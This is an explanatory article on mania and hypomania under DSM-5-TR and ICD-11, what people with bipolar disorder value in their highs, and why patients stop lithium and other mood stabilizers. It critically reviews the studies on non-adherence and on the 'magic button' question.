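# Mania, hypomania and the refusal of mood stabilizers: when good feeling is treated as illness

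## What are mania and hypomania, and what do mood stabilizers do?

Bipolar disorder, formerly called manic-depressive illness, involves recurring episodes of depression and of abnormally high mood and energy. The high episodes are called mania or, when milder, hypomania, and the term elevated mood covers both. Between episodes, many people return to their ordinary mood, which clinicians call euthymia. Psychiatrists try to prevent new episodes with mood stabilizers, drugs that patients take for years and often for life. Lithium is the oldest still in use. Some patients refuse these drugs or stop taking them, and some of them say they valued the highs. Their doctors generally want to prevent the highs anyway, including those that feel wonderful. Whether doctors have good reason to do this is partly a medical question and partly a philosophical one, and both parts depend on what the clinical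 terms cover.

### The line between mania and hypomania

Clinicians use two manuals for diagnosis. One is the American Psychiatric Association's Diagnostic and Statistical Manual. Its current edition, DSM-5-TR, keeps the core criteria and minimum durations of the 2013 edition, according to *Reconceptualizing bipolar disorder through an integrative biological lens*, a 2026 review. The other is the World Health Organization's (WHO) International Classification of Diseases. Countries began reporting health statistics under its eleventh revision, ICD-11, in January 2022, and WHO published the version for clinicians, *Clinical descriptions and diagnostic requirements for ICD-11 mental, behavioural and neurodevelopmental disorders*, in 2024.

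Under DSM-5-TR a manic episode lasts at least a week, or any length of time if the person has to go into hospital. The person's mood is abnormally elevated, expansive or irritable, and activity or energy is abnormally high. At least three of seven further symptoms must be present, or four if the mood is only irritable:

- inflated self-esteem or grandiosity
- less need for sleep, so that three hours may feel like enough
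- more talk than usual, or pressure to keep talking
- racing thoughts
- distractibility
- a rise in purposeful activity, or agitation
- a rush into activities likely to end badly, such as spending sprees or foolish investments

The episode must also markedly impair work or social life, require hospital care to prevent harm, or include psychosis (delusions or hallucinations). The ICD-11 wording, reprinted in Find-A-Code's *6A60 Bipolar type I disorder*, is similar but sets no minimum number of symptoms.

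Hypomania has nearly the same symptoms as mania. DSM-5-TR requires at least four consecutive days of symptoms and a clear change from the person's usual functioning that other people can see. ICD-11 requires "several days" and a change from the person's typical mood, energy and behaviour. Under both manuals, the episode must not markedly impair the person's life, require hospital treatment or include psychosis.

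So the symptom list does almost nothing to separate the two diagnoses, and duration helps little, since a hypomania can last three weeks and still be a hypomania. Unless the person is psychotic, the distinction depends on impairment, and neither manual has a measure of how much impairment is "marked". Suppose a freelance designer and a nurse on fixed shifts have the same symptoms for ten days. The designer works through the nights and loses no clients, while the nurse misses three shifts and faces a disciplinary hearing. A clinician could reasonably call the designer hypomanic and the nurse manic, though the difference lies mostly in their jobs. The hospital criterion has a similar weakness, because admission depends on available beds, local law and how much a family can cope with, as well as on the patient's state.

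The use of the word "hypomania" has also changed. Under ICD-10, the previous revision, a person could have considerable trouble at work and still be diagnosed with hypomania. Around the year 2000, British psychiatrists often used "hypomanic" for hospital inpatients who would have been classed as manic under the American manual. Older British statements about hypomania may therefore concern people who were much more ill than the word now suggests.

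Angst, Ajdacic-Gross and Rössler (2020), in *Bipolar disorders in ICD-11*, applied the ICD-11 and DSM-5 criteria to 475 people from a study that interviewed young adults in the canton of Zurich repeatedly until they were about fifty. Weighted to the general population, the rate of mania was similar under both manuals, at 5.4% by ICD-11 and 4.7% by DSM-5, but the rate of hypomania was 9.9% by ICD-11 and 2.2% by DSM-5. Of the 48 people with hypomania by ICD-11, only 10 also had it by DSM-5, and another 37 had what would count under DSM-5 as manic symptoms short of an episode. The absolute numbers deserve little trust, because the sample was small, the ICD-11 text was not yet final, and both rates of mania are well above the 1% or so that large surveys usually find for bipolar I. The gap between the manuals is more informative. The researchers read ICD-11's "several days" as four or more, so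 duration doesn't explain the gap. Most of it comes from how strictly each manual requires a definite change in functioning that others can observe.

A second line separates hypomania from an unusually good week. *ICD-11 and bipolar II disorder*, a 2023 editorial, criticizes ICD-11 for not marking this boundary clearly. It also points out that, under ICD-11, hypomania in someone who has never had another kind of mood episode is not a mood disorder. A person who was occasionally hypomanic but never depressed would therefore have no diagnosis, even if friends found the hypomania very odd.

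Both manuals define bipolar disorders by the episodes a person has had. Bipolar I disorder requires at least one manic episode (in ICD-11, a manic or mixed one). Depressive episodes usually occur as well, but the diagnosis doesn't require them. Bipolar II disorder requires at least one hypomanic episode and at least one depressive episode, with no history of manic or mixed episodes, according to the ICD-11 definition in Find-A-Code's *6A61 Bipolar type II disorder*. People with bipolar I have hypomanic episodes too, but they also have a known history of worse highs, which is one reason a doctor may respond differently to the same pleasant week in two patients.

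### How often the high is a happy one

A person can be manic without being happy, because irritable mood meets the criteria as well as the euphoria popularly associated with mania. Coelho, Machado and colleagues (2023), in *Elevated versus irritable mood*, reviewed the records of 143 people admitted to one Portuguese hospital with mania, and classed 39.9% as euphoric and the rest as irritable. *Irritability in the Mix*, a 2026 study, cites findings of dysphoria, a group of symptoms that includes irritability, hostility and aggression, in up to 72% of patients with mania. It also cites a long-term follow-up in which people with bipolar disorder were irritable about half the time whatever their mood state, so not all of this irritability is part of the mania itself.

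A person can also have depressive symptoms during a high, which clinicians call a mixed state. ICD-11 treats this as a separate type of episode, in which several prominent manic and several prominent depressive symptoms occur together, or alternate from day to day or within a day, for at least two weeks. DSM-5-TR instead adds the label "with mixed features" to a manic or hypomanic episode if the person has at least three depressive symptoms from a list that includes low mood, loss of interest, feelings of worthlessness and thoughts of death, but not irritability.

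The most detailed figures come from a network of American, Dutch and German clinics that regularly rated its outpatients' symptoms, whatever state they were in. *Mania and bipolar depression* (Born, Grunze and colleagues, 2021) analysed 17,937 visits by 806 of these patients. When visits were sorted by total score on a standard mania scale, 41% of the hypomanic visits and 32% of the manic ones met the test for mixed features. When they were sorted by four core manic symptoms, the figure was 48% for both. Women met the test at 55% of their hypomanic visits and men at 39%. On average, patients had more severe depressive symptoms at hypomanic and manic visits than at all their other visits, including those when they were depressed. These percentages are probably towards the high end, because the study used its own approximation of the DSM criteria and a mild rating was enough for most symptoms.

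Other estimates vary widely with method. A review, *The State of the Art of the DSM-5 “with Mixed Features” Specifier*, found that between 4.3% and 58.6% of manic and hypomanic episodes had mixed features. In *Evaluating depressive symptoms in hypomanic and manic episodes*, psychiatrists judged that 46% of their patients with mania met the DSM-5 criteria for mixed features and that 75% had at least one depressive symptom. Before they saw the criteria, the same psychiatrists had estimated that about 36% had depressive symptoms. The older and much stricter DSM-IV definition gave a lower figure. *Clinical research diagnostic criteria for bipolar illness (CRDC-BP)* describes an analysis of 2,179 people in drug trials for acute mania, of whom 644, or 30%, counted as mixed. Still, the largest group the analysis identified, 54% of the patients, was the one with depressive symptoms.

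Probably a third to a half of the manic and hypomanic episodes that clinicians see include substantial depressive symptoms, and many of the others seem more angry than joyful. But people whose hypomania is mild and pleasant have little reason to see a psychiatrist, so pleasant episodes are probably more common in the general population than in clinics.

### Lithium and the other mood stabilizers

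KEGG, a Japanese biomedical database, lists lithium, the epilepsy drugs valproate and carbamazepine, and some antipsychotics as having solid evidence for treating a mania that is already under way. Some of the same drugs also help prevent further episodes. In trials from the early 1970s onwards, patients taking lithium, a simple salt usually given as lithium carbonate, had fewer manic relapses than those taking placebo. Valproate is a common alternative, but it can damage the liver and seriously harm an unborn child. Lamotrigine, another epilepsy drug, does more to prevent depressions than highs, which may matter to a patient who would like to lose only the depressions. Doctors raise its dose slowly because it can cause a rare but dangerous rash. They also use several newer antipsychotics for long-term prevention, including quetiapine, olanzapine and aripiprazole. Patients taking olanzapine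 or quetiapine often complain of weight gain.

None of these drugs reliably eliminates episodes. Dunner (1998) notes in the clinical review *Lithium Carbonate* that patients on long-term lithium often still have mild "breakthrough" episodes, more often hypomania than full mania. When a patient has a hypomanic breakthrough, Dunner may raise the dose of the mood stabilizer, add a sedative, schedule more frequent visits and talk with the family, because he thinks mania may follow and depression probably will.

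Lithium needs closer monitoring than most drugs because the useful dose is close to the harmful one. People clear the drug at different rates, so doctors measure the serum lithium level, its concentration in the liquid part of the blood, usually about twelve hours after the last dose. Dunner aims for at least 0.5 milliequivalents per litre, since lower levels may protect less well, and expects more kidney abnormalities and other side effects above 0.8. Lithium leaves the body through the kidneys, and dehydration, a sudden cut in salt or a course of ibuprofen can raise the level even when the dose has not changed. Toxic levels can cause violent shaking, confusion, seizures and death. American doctors abandoned lithium in the early 1950s after it poisoned people who used it as a substitute for table salt, and took it up again as a psychiatric drug about two decades later.

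Patients taking lithium need regular blood tests. Dunner recommends kidney and thyroid tests before treatment, frequent lithium levels until the dose is right, all three tests every two to three months for the first half year, and then at least every six to twelve months throughout treatment. The thyroid is tested because lithium can make it underactive, which causes fatigue.

According to Dunner, most patients have few side effects once they are on a steady dose of lithium. The troublesome ones he lists are tremor, passing a lot of urine, weight gain, complaints of memory loss, and complaints of "not being high". The last is an odd side effect to list, because doctors prescribe lithium to prevent highs. Lithium's effects on feeling and thought are harder to determine than its effects on the kidneys, and researchers have studied them separately.

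### Insight and non-adherence

Clinicians use the word insight for a patient's recognition that he or she is ill and may need treatment. Insight can be partial: a person may accept the diagnosis but deny being ill this week, or accept both and still see no need for drugs. People in a manic episode often have little insight, and psychiatrists treat that as a symptom. The mania scale that Born and colleagues used has an item for insight, on which a patient who denies any change in behaviour scores higher than one who admits to being ill. The item contributes at most 4 of the scale's 60 points, but a person who says "I am not ill, I am happy" still adds slightly to the evidence of illness. That judgement may well be right in most cases, but it is awkward when the patient agrees about all the facts (the short nights, the spending, the likely depression afterwards) and disagrees only about whether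 the mood is worth having.

Non-adherence, which older papers call non-compliance, means taking less of a prescribed drug than agreed, or none. It covers people who forget a dose at weekends, quietly halve the dose or stop outright, whatever the reason. A low serum level can show that someone isn't taking lithium as agreed, but not why. Dunner's remedies are a low starting dose, slow increases, one dose at bedtime, and education for the patient and the family. These suit people who stop because they have side effects or get muddled, but are less useful for someone who wants the hypomania back.

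### Four ways for a good feeling to be unwanted

Calling a hypomania "unwanted" can leave out who doesn't want it. A teacher in her second week of hypomania might be sleeping four hours a night, have started a novel, talk over everyone at dinner and feel better than she has in years.

Her psychiatrist may not want the mood to continue, mainly because of what may come after it, even if he agrees that it is pleasant and has so far done no damage. His objection rests on a prediction, so it is only as strong as the evidence about what usually follows such weeks in patients like her.

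Her husband may not want it because it is hard to live with now. The DSM criteria require that other people can see the change, so relatives often supply some of the evidence for a diagnosis. But they can notice a change without minding it, and some families enjoy the company of a hypomanic relative, at least for a while. Angst and colleagues remark that the social and subjective consequences of hypomanic episodes are not always undesirable, and that the episodes can go with greater capacity for work and more creativity.

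The teacher may later reject how she felt, when she is back to her usual mood and reading the novel, or when she is depressed and paying off the credit card. Or she may remember that fortnight as the best of her year.

A patient may also not want the episode while it is happening. This is common in irritable and mixed states, when the person is suffering and may ask for relief, so doctor and patient want the same thing. It can also happen in a mood that feels good. Dunner asks patients who switch rapidly between moods to keep a daily mood calendar. If the switches come at predictable times, they can take more medication shortly before a hypomania is due. A patient who does this when she already feels the first lift is trying to end a mood she is enjoying.

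## What do people value in elevated moods, and would they give them up?

Patients who take extra medication at the first sign of hypomania have decided that the mood isn't worth the consequences. Others decide that it is, and for a long time researchers hardly asked what those people thought they would lose without it. In *Clouds and silver linings*, Jamison, Gerner and colleagues (1980) asked 61 outpatients about this and knew of no earlier systematic study. Kay Redfield Jamison, who led the work, is an American clinical psychologist who later wrote a memoir of her own bipolar disorder.

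### What people say they gain

Of the 61 patients, 35 had bipolar disorder and 26 had unipolar depression, meaning depressions without highs. All were in a normal mood or at most mildly depressed when they answered. The researchers asked whether mood swings had made them different from most people in sensitivity, sexual enjoyment, productivity, creativity and social ease, with four possible answers from "yes, definitely" to "definitely not". The bipolar patients also rated how these traits changed during their highs. Most bipolar patients, but few unipolar patients, thought their illness had improved their lives in at least one important way.

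The men rated social ease as the most important gain of hypomania, while the women gave about equal weight to social ease, productivity and sexual intensity. Women also chose "very much increased" more often, but when "somewhat increased" is included, the difference was statistically significant only for productivity. With 20 women and 15 men, one man's answer moves the male percentage by almost seven points, so these differences are suggestive at best.

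The researchers admitted that their wording might have invited favourable answers, since they had offered patients a list of good things to agree with. In 2012 Gordon Parker and colleagues, at a depression clinic in Sydney, used a more open format. They asked patients whether a mood disorder can have advantages and, if so, to describe any they had experienced. According to *Magic Buttons, Silver Linings, and Two-Edged Swords* (2012), a sceptical blog post about this literature, 62% of the 111 bipolar patients who replied saw some advantage, against 22% of 224 unipolar patients. But no single benefit came up often. Among the bipolar patients, 18% mentioned empathy, 14% creativity, 12% self-awareness and 8% productivity. Creativity does far better when researchers ask about it directly: in another Australian study, 82% of 219 bipolar patients reported being creative when high. (Whether they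 really were is a separate question.)

Among the unipolar patients, 14% mentioned empathy and 9% self-awareness, not far below the bipolar figures, but only 1% mentioned creativity and none mentioned productivity. So much of the empathy that people credit to bipolar disorder probably comes from having been depressed, while the gains in creativity and productivity more likely come from the highs.

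For *Bipolar Disorder is a Two-Edged Sword*, Lobban, Taylor and colleagues (2012) interviewed ten people in Britain, six with bipolar I and four with bipolar II, mostly found through user-led charities. The interviewer told participants that she had the diagnosis too. They described sharper senses, clearer thought, and difficult work that suddenly felt easy. One compared it to having a brighter bulb in his head. Another, Rebecca, thought that highs enhanced talents she already had, such as sport, but would never let her sing in tune. Participants also described feeling closer to other people, and most regarded being bipolar as a gift or a piece of luck.

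Some of what they valued was not pleasant. One man drew on his psychotic ideas about demons and witches for his writing. Another, who conducted funerals, said that having known darkness himself helped him with bereaved parents. Four of the ten had seriously attempted suicide, and several thought that the good parts could not exist without the pain. Only one spoke of bipolar disorder as an illness separate from himself. One participant, Raphael, explained why doctors seldom hear this: "that's bad insight, you have to say it's all terrible, and it isn't." If other patients think the same, clinicians probably underestimate how much people value their highs.

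The recruits had volunteered for a study called "Positive Aspects of Bipolar Disorder", and the researchers relied on the recruits' own accounts of the benefits, which friends might have described differently. A later review, *Positive beliefs about mania held by individuals with bipolar disorder* (Luksaite, Maguire and colleagues, 2026), combined 13 studies with 610 bipolar participants. It grouped the benefits under enjoyment, vitality, better relations with oneself and others, ability and achievement, and creativity. It has a similar limit, because it excluded participants who reported nothing positive. The review is therefore a good catalogue of what people like about mania, but it can't show how common these views are.

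In one study in the review, Russell and Moss interviewed four people about happiness and about being high. The participants enjoyed the excitement of being high but associated it with chaos and damaged relationships, while they associated happiness with peace, self-acceptance and belonging.

### Highs without the depressions

In most of these accounts depression is part of the price. David Ho, a clinical psychologist who has worked in the United States and Hong Kong, says he never paid it. BPS Research Digest's *Psychologist who experiences mania without depression says "madness" can be enriching* (2016) summarizes an essay in which Ho reports 17 episodes of elevated mood between 1997 and 2015, each lasting from a week to two months, with no depression in between. (How psychiatrists classify such a pattern is a matter for a later section.)

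Ho writes that he became more generous and loving, felt a mystical calm, and danced almost every night on a cruise without his usual inhibition. He also reports insomnia, mental exhaustion, occasional confusion and anguish, and he once broke down in tears while lecturing on the 1989 killings in Beijing. His episodes sometimes upset his friends and family. Over the years he learned to recognize when one was coming and to take precautions in public. His aim is "to lead a dignified normal life enriched by madness."

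His case matters because the usual objection to enjoying a high, that a depression will follow, doesn't apply to him, but it is weak evidence. Ho says that he suddenly played the board game Weiqi (Go) at an advanced level, and that he healed a badly injured knee by directing energy through his body. Nobody independent has confirmed these feats. Inflated self-belief is also a symptom of mania, so people's own accounts of what they achieved while manic especially need checking. His account is more reliable on how the episodes felt and whether he is glad to have had them.

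### Would they press the button?

People can value some of their highs and still want to be rid of the disorder. In a 2006 BBC documentary about bipolar disorder, the British actor Stephen Fry, who has the condition, asked others with it whether they would press a button to take it away. Lobban and colleagues report that nobody said yes. Addelman (2018) writes that most would not press it, in a University of Manchester press release titled *New study sheds light on Stephen Fry's portrayal of manic depression*. But Fry had talked largely to celebrities and high achievers, who are the people with bipolar disorder most likely to feel they have benefited from it.

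The largest survey to ask a similar question came from a charity, the Bipolar Foundation, in 2008. Of 3,330 adults with bipolar disorder, 54% said that they would definitely push a button to eradicate the illness. The word "definitely" implies that the survey also offered weaker answers, so the other 46% may include people who would probably push the button or didn't know, as well as people who wanted to keep the illness.

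The title of Parker and colleagues' 2012 paper includes the "magic button question" and the words "If you could live your life again", but they never asked patients that question. In their study, 62% agreed that the disorder can have advantages, which someone could believe and still want to be rid of it.

Siri Folstad and Warren Mansell, at the University of Manchester, asked 103 people online, 80 of them women, who said they had a bipolar diagnosis, whether they would permanently remove the disorder. According to Addelman, 26 would keep it and 77 would remove it; Luksaite and colleagues give 75 for the second group. Those who would keep it mentioned the fun of mania and qualities such as empathy, and people who saw the disorder as part of their identity were less likely to want it gone. Luksaite and colleagues cite this study for their estimate that 25–30% of people with bipolar disorder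 are ambivalent about mania. That seems to confuse ambivalence about mania with wanting to keep the disorder. By their definition, an ambivalent person thinks that mania causes problems but can also be enjoyable or useful, and many of those who would remove the disorder might agree.

In a more recent American study, *On being and having*, Ponticiello, Chang and colleagues (2025) offered 20 people a magic wand instead of a button and found an even split. All 20 were stable, meaning that they had a job or were in education, had a home, and had been out of hospital for at least six months. Three-quarters had bipolar II. Those who declined the wand said that it would take away part of their compassion or emotions, or that God had given them the disorder for a reason. Those who accepted included a man who said "Screw the papers and give me my health", although he had written so fluently when high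 that it felt like taking dictation.

### Who answers, and in what mood

The share who would keep the disorder runs from about a quarter in the Manchester survey to everyone or nearly everyone in Fry's film. Much of that difference probably comes from who was asked. The Yale interviewers found their participants through acquaintances and social media, looked for people who were functioning well, and included two members of their own team. The half-and-half split among them is weak evidence of what patients who have lost their jobs or homes would choose.

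Non-response could matter a lot in Parker's study. The clinic approached 885 patients and 335 replied. If bipolar disorder was as common among those who didn't reply as among those who did, about 180 of them had it. The share of bipolar patients who saw an advantage in the disorder would then be about 24% if none of the 180 did and about 86% if all of them did, compared with the reported 62%. Of the bipolar patients who replied, 92 had bipolar II and only 19 had bipolar I, so the answers mostly describe people whose highs had been mild. At the other extreme, clinic samples miss people with pleasant hypomanias who never see a psychiatrist, and who would probably be the least willing to press the button.

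People's mood when they answer is harder to account for. A hypomanic person would presumably be reluctant to press the button, and someone in a deep depression might press it at once. Lobban and colleagues discarded two interviews because the participants turned out to be hypomanic, and Jamison's patients were all in an ordinary or slightly low mood. Parker and colleagues found that current mood made no difference to whether patients named an advantage, but their patients filled in the forms before an appointment at a depression clinic, so probably few of them were in an elevated mood. So most of the answers describe highs remembered in a normal or low mood. Low mood might make the highs look better by contrast, or it might remind people of what the highs led to. None of these studies asked the same people in both states, which would test this directly.

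### Wanting the disorder and wanting the highs

A button that removes bipolar disorder would remove the highs, the depressions, the diagnosis, and perhaps a person's sense of who they are, and someone could refuse it because of any of these. One woman in the Yale study turned down the wand because the disorder had "made me who I am today." But a wand waved today would not change her past, so her reason fits Parker's unasked question about living life again better than the question she was answering.

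Some people are also attached to conditions that don't involve euphoria, such as attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). *Comparison of the burden of illness for adults with ADHD*, a study in seven countries, asked 108 adults with ADHD whether they would have it taken away. Thirty said yes, 38 said no, 17 were ambivalent and the rest didn't answer. Many of the adults described ADHD as part of their personality. A smaller share wanted to be rid of their condition than in the Manchester bipolar survey.

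Jamison's own answer also depends on something other than the highs, since she says she would choose bipolar disorder only if lithium worked for her. Lobban and colleagues open their paper with her remark, from her memoir *An Unquiet Mind*, that given the choice she thinks she would choose to have the illness. Their quotation leaves out what she says first, that if lithium were not available, or didn't work for her, the answer would be a simple no.

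Folstad and Mansell have come closest to testing the wish for highs alone, with their second question, about a button that would let people switch the disorder on and off as they liked. Luksaite and colleagues report that 49 of the 103 would remove the disorder "only if the effect was reversible". That can't be right as worded, because 75 had already agreed to remove it permanently. More likely, 49 said yes to the reversible button when asked about it separately. If so, the switch was less popular than permanent removal, which is surprising, since a person with the switch could always leave the disorder off. Perhaps some respondents didn't trust themselves to do that, though that is a guess.

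Other signs suggest that many people would like the highs without the rest of the disorder. Mansell thinks that the patients who want to keep the disorder would happily take high moods without it if they could. Thomas Richardson, one of the reviewers, has described a bipolar relapse prevention group in which only one of ten members wanted to stop mania. A man in the Yale study called hypomania the best time he had known and wished everybody could experience it once, but added that it ends in depression and so can't last. A woman in the same study called mania "a good drug" with a bad comedown.

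None of these studies offered people a hypothetical button that removes only their depressions. The share who would press it would best measure how much people value elevated mood for itself. Lamotrigine is at best a weak real-world version of such a button. Whether people give up their drugs for the sake of the highs is a separate question, because it concerns what they do rather than what they say they would choose.

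### People who hold good feeling down

Some people with bipolar disorder instead avoid things that might make them happy. Edge, Miller and colleagues (2012), in *People with bipolar I disorder report avoiding rewarding activities*, recruited 90 people with bipolar I around Miami and Palo Alto, along with 72 people of similar age and sex who had never had a mood disorder. They waited until the bipolar participants' symptoms were in remission and excluded anyone taking older antipsychotics, because those drugs can blunt pleasure.

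Both groups filled in a questionnaire about how they respond when they feel happy or excited. Eight of its 17 items measure "dampening", or responding to a good mood with thoughts that weaken it, such as "I don't deserve this" or "my streak of luck is going to end". The bipolar group reported more dampening than the other group.

Sixty of the bipolar participants also completed a questionnaire that the team had written during the study. It asked whether they had become manic after successes such as falling in love or doing well at school, and whether they avoided or limited rewarding social, romantic, family, educational, work or creative activities to prevent mania. Most reported avoiding at least one. This is easy to report when the list is long, but it does mean that many people had given up something they wanted in order to stay well.

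The team tested whether the answers matched behaviour. Thirty-four bipolar participants rated their mood before and after spending five minutes imagining a dream coming true while upbeat music played. Mood rose more in those who said they usually dwell on good feelings, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.40 on the two relevant scales. It rose less in those who said they dampen them, but that correlation, of −0.32, fell just short of statistical significance.

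Fear of mania explains avoidance better than it explains dampening. The avoidance questions explicitly mention preventing mania, and people who reported more mania after successes tended to avoid more (a correlation of 0.30) but not to dampen more (0.05). The dampening thought "I don't deserve this" also sounds more like low self-esteem than a precaution. People who dampened more had a lower quality of life, but a single round of questionnaires can't show whether the dampening made life worse or a worse life prompted the dampening.

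Dampening a good mood may not work as a precaution. Gilbert, Nolen-Hoeksema and Gruber (2013), in *Positive emotion dysregulation across mood disorders*, found that in people with bipolar disorder it predicted later increases in both manic and depressive symptoms. The follow-up lasted six months, according to *Exploring factors associated with personal recovery in bipolar disorder*. People may dampen more when they can already feel an episode approaching, which would also explain the finding. Changing what one does looks more promising than arguing oneself out of a good mood. Edge and colleagues cite an 18-month follow-up in which people who cut back on excessive activity at the first signs of mania later had fewer manic symptoms, while people who enjoyed the high had more.

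People can become suspicious of ordinary happiness too. A woman in the Yale study said that on her good days people close to her ask whether she is happy or "running manic", and she wonders whether she is "not allowed to 'just' be happy". *Cognitive behavioural therapy for social anxiety disorder in people with bipolar disorder*, a report on a series of patients, describes several who feared that noticing good things about themselves would bring on mania. One man distrusted every kind thought about himself because his mind had tricked him when he was manic. His therapist had him list how his present situation differed from that episode. The first difference was that he now slept eight hours a night.

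## Do people stop their medication because they miss the highs?

Doctors often attribute non-adherence in bipolar disorder to the pleasure of the highs. Kay Jamison, who for a time resisted lithium herself, has helped to spread this explanation. AJMC's *Human nature limits good medication adherence in bipolar patients, Jamison says* reports that, at a psychiatric congress in San Diego, she put adherence at only about 40% to 45% and said that patients may miss the mild high that many associate with creative periods. Some patients certainly do miss it, but most studies of whether patients stop treatment for that reason point to other reasons.

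### Where the claim came from

People have been stopping lithium for as long as psychiatrists have been prescribing it. *Are Illness Concepts a Powerful Predictor of Adherence to Prophylactic Treatment* (Kleindienst and Greil, 2004) quotes the Australian psychiatrist John Cade on the first manic patient he treated successfully, a case he reported in 1949. The man went back to his old job, grew "lackadaisical" about his medicine, stopped it and had to return to hospital, but nothing in the quotation suggests that he missed being manic.

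The idea that people stop their medication because they miss the highs became familiar in the 1970s. In 1971 two New York psychiatrists, Phillip Polatin and Ronald Fieve, wrote about patients who rejected lithium, including creative people who did their best work when hypomanic and complained that the drug took away their drive. In a 1975 article on why patients with manic-depressive illness stop lithium, Theodore Van Putten also listed the loss of the highs as a reason. Both articles drew on clinical experience, which can show that some patients stop for this reason but not how many. Clinicians are also more likely to write about a patient with an interesting complaint than one who stopped because of diarrhoea.

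Jamison, Robert Gerner and Frederick Goodwin published the first systematic study in 1979, a survey of patients' and physicians' attitudes to lithium. Some patients reported missing their highs, and Kleindienst and Greil cite the survey for that reason and for dislike of having one's moods controlled by medication. But later reviewers say the most common reasons in the survey were feeling depressed, being bothered by the idea that medication controlled one's moods, and being bothered by having a long-term illness. Missing highs therefore doesn't seem to have been a leading reason, even in the survey that people cite for it.

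Four small European studies followed in the 1980s and 1990s, with between 20 and 64 patients each. *Reasons for lithium discontinuation in men and women with bipolar disorder* (Öhlund, Ott and colleagues, 2018) compares their results. In three of them (McCreadie and colleagues in south-west Scotland, Maarbjerg and colleagues in Denmark, Nilsson and Axelsson in Sweden), side effects were the most common reason for stopping. In the fourth, Schumann and colleagues found that "internal resistance to treatment" was more common than side effects. That phrase could cover patients who want their hypomania back, but also those who dislike pills or doubt that lithium works. Studies this small are poor at detecting uncommon reasons. If one patient in twenty stops for the highs, a sample of 20 will include about one such person, or none.

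### How many people stop, and who they are

Estimates of non-adherence depend heavily on the definition. Scott and Pope (2002), in *Nonadherence With Mood Stabilizers*, note that studies found rates below 20% when they counted only people who took none of their medication, and about 50% when they counted anyone who had stopped against advice in the past two years. They also cite a study of over 1,000 lithium patients, in which the median time before someone first chose to stop was 76 days. *Reasons for discontinuing and restarting lithium multiple times* (Truedson, Vallianatou and colleagues, 2025) cites a more recent Canadian study of 14,008 people prescribed lithium, 61.6% of whom stopped at some point between 2009 and 2018. Most of them stopped in the first year, and people aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to stop. The Canadian researchers didn't report why people stopped.

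In their own study, Scott and Pope interviewed 98 patients from a British laboratory's list of people whose blood levels of mood stabilizers were being checked. Of these, 78 had bipolar disorder and 20 had unipolar depression. Forty-six had been non-adherent against medical advice at some time in the past two years. Of the 92 who answered questions about taking their tablets, 29 had missed at least 30% of their medication in the past month, which the researchers called partial adherence. These 29 were much more likely than the others to have a drug level below the recommended range (62% against 21%), so their answers were probably fairly honest.

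The partially adherent patients were best distinguished from the rest by a history of non-adherence, a tendency to deny how severe their illness was, and more years on the drug (6.9 against 3.8 on average). A statistical model with these three factors classified 80% of patients correctly, but guessing "adherent" every time would have been right for 68%, because 63 of the 92 were adherent. When the researchers dropped the history of non-adherence, which they had also used to choose their measure, the model was right for about three-quarters of the patients.

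The two groups reported similar levels of side effects, but the partially adherent were more afraid of side effects and more opposed to preventive treatment in general. The questionnaire measured seven kinds of attitude, none of which concerned the highs. One of the seven, "denial of severity", may have captured some of the wish for the highs. A patient who thinks his hypomanias do no harm would presumably score high on it, whether he is underestimating a dangerous illness or correctly judging a mild one.

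A newer meta-analysis has the same gap. Bartoli, Cavaleri and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical and Sociodemographic Correlates of Poor Medication Adherence*, pooled 19 studies that measured adherence by clinical assessment or drug test rather than by patients' reports alone. Rates of poor adherence ran from 13.9% to 69.3%. People with poor adherence had had more manic episodes and slightly more mixed ones, but not clearly more depressive ones. This would fit with some people stopping to get their highs back, but also with people skipping their drugs for any reason and then becoming manic. The difference in manic episodes was small, about a third of a standard deviation. People with poor adherence also had lower insight, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. But clinicians may rate a patient's insight as low because he doesn't want his medication, in which case the rating partly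 restates the refusal it is supposed to explain. Bartoli and colleagues rate the evidence as generally weak.

Doctors often don't know that a patient has stopped. MDedge, a medical news site, describes a survey by Baldessarini of 131 psychiatrists and 429 of their bipolar patients. Of the patients, 34% said they had missed at least one dose in the past ten days, while the psychiatrists recognized 18% as non-adherent. Scott and Pope asked their patients whether a clinician had ever asked about difficulties taking medication, and only three said yes. If that is typical, many clinicians form their ideas about why patients stop without asking them.

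### The same questions for patients and clinicians

A year later, Pope and Scott (2003) tested those ideas directly in *Do clinicians understand why individuals stop taking lithium?* They gave 72 people on lithium a questionnaire called "Reasons for Stopping Medication". Thirty-nine were adherent and 33 had previously been non-adherent. Forty-one clinicians treating these patients filled in the same questionnaire.

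Patients most often endorsed three reasons: being bothered by the idea that medication controlled their moods, being bothered by the idea of a chronic illness, and feeling depressed. Reviewers report the same three from Jamison's 1979 survey. The clinicians instead thought the most likely reasons were "missing highs" and "felt well, saw no need to take medication".

Pope and Scott measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. The W for adherent and non-adherent patients was 0.059, which is almost no agreement, although Pope and Scott describe these patients as agreeing closely. The P value of 0.001 means only that this slight agreement was unlikely to be due to chance. The W for patients and clinicians was 0.019, which chance could easily produce. A separate test found that the two groups differed in their main reasons, with a chi-squared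 of 61.1 on 40 degrees of freedom. The abstract gives P = 0.005, but those figures correspond to about 0.02. The difference is still statistically significant, though less clear-cut than the abstract suggests.

The study may understate how often people stop lithium because they miss the highs, for several reasons. The most important is that Pope and Scott found their patients through laboratory records of people receiving lithium. Someone who had stopped taking it two years earlier to get the highs back, and had avoided psychiatrists ever since, could not have been in the sample. The 39 adherent patients were also predicting why they might stop, which is easier to get wrong than explaining why they had stopped. And some patients probably had unipolar depression, so they had no highs to miss. The 2002 study also included 72 people on lithium, very likely the same ones, and a fifth of its whole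 sample had unipolar depression.

The categories overlap. A woman who says she is bothered that medication controls her moods may miss her highs, or she may dislike the idea of being controlled. Someone who stops because he feels depressed may think that lithium isn't working, or he may hope his mood will rise again without it. Patients may also not mention the highs to a professional because, as one of Lobban's interviewees put it, praising any part of the illness counts as bad insight. It would take a longer interview to distinguish these reasons.

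Still, the clinicians' ranking isn't well supported either. Pope and Scott think that patients worry about what having a mood disorder and taking medication for it implies about them. Clinicians who think patients stop only because they miss the highs are likely to overlook this. A doctor who believes that a patient misses mania will probably warn her about its dangers, which won't help if she objects to thinking of herself as a lifelong psychiatric patient.

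One possible reason clinicians got this wrong is that they see many patients again only after a relapse. Truedson and colleagues studied people in London who had stopped lithium at least three times, and found that 65 of 123 first restarts followed a manic episode and only 15 followed a depressive one. Mania after stopping doesn't show that the person stopped in order to have it, but a psychiatrist who keeps meeting non-adherent patients when they are manic, and hears some of them say they have never felt better, could easily conclude that they wanted the mania.

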